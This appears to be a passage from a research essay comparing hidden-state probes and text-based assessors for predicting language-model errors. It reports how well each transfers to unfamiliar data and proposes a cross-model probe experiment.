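Probes often transfer badly as well. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes trained to estimate a model's uncertainty worked well on familiar data but largely failed on new data. With one exception, none of them beat the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training but is available only after the model has answered.

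In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the AUROC of a hidden-state probe fell from 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on new data. A score based on how widely the model spread its attention over the text reached 0.74 on the new data without any training. The models' internal computations therefore still contained a useful signal, although the probe had mostly stopped working.

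The probes in these results probably transferred poorly because they had learned patterns too specific to their training data, which is a more natural explanation than that hidden states contain only information about topics. A text classifier that fails on new topics may fail for the same reason, so poor transfer does not prove that a predictor's input contains only topic information.

Text-based predictors can transfer when they learn from a wider range of questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* trained assessors on the results of language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and withheld some tasks for testing. The AUROCs on the withheld tasks were:

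| Assessor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ratings of each question's demands | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.79 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.74 |

GPT-4o rated questions from 0 to 5 on scales such as knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is, following written descriptions and examples of each level. A rating of 4 for scientific knowledge is supposed to mean the same thing in every task, which is why an assessor trained on ratings can work on tasks it has not encountered. Weights fitted to an embedding may not keep the same meaning from one task to another.

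These AUROCs are not directly comparable with those for Cities or Medals. If the withheld tasks were scored together, an assessor could raise its AUROC by telling easy tasks from hard ones, whereas Cencerrado and colleagues scored each dataset separately. GPT-4o's ratings may also reflect its own factual knowledge, as could those of any strong outside observer. Still, the results show that predictors without access to the target model can work on topics they were not trained on.

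The assessor's poor score on Cities is therefore evidence that training on TriviaQA did not give it the ability to recognize a hard city question, not that the question lacks the necessary information. The probe's good score shows that its direction is not tied to the topics in TriviaQA. It does not show that the direction tracks the target model's own confidence, because a direction that tracked difficulty for language models in general would transfer just as well.

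Peer probes could help separate these two possibilities. An experimenter could use Mistral's hidden states to learn a direction that predicts Llama's errors on TriviaQA, then test it on Llama's errors on Cities. If a direction learned from Llama's own hidden states transferred clearly better, and one learned from Mistral's did better in the reverse test on Mistral's errors, general difficulty would be a poor explanation. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because Mistral and Llama probably recall many of the same facts about cities.
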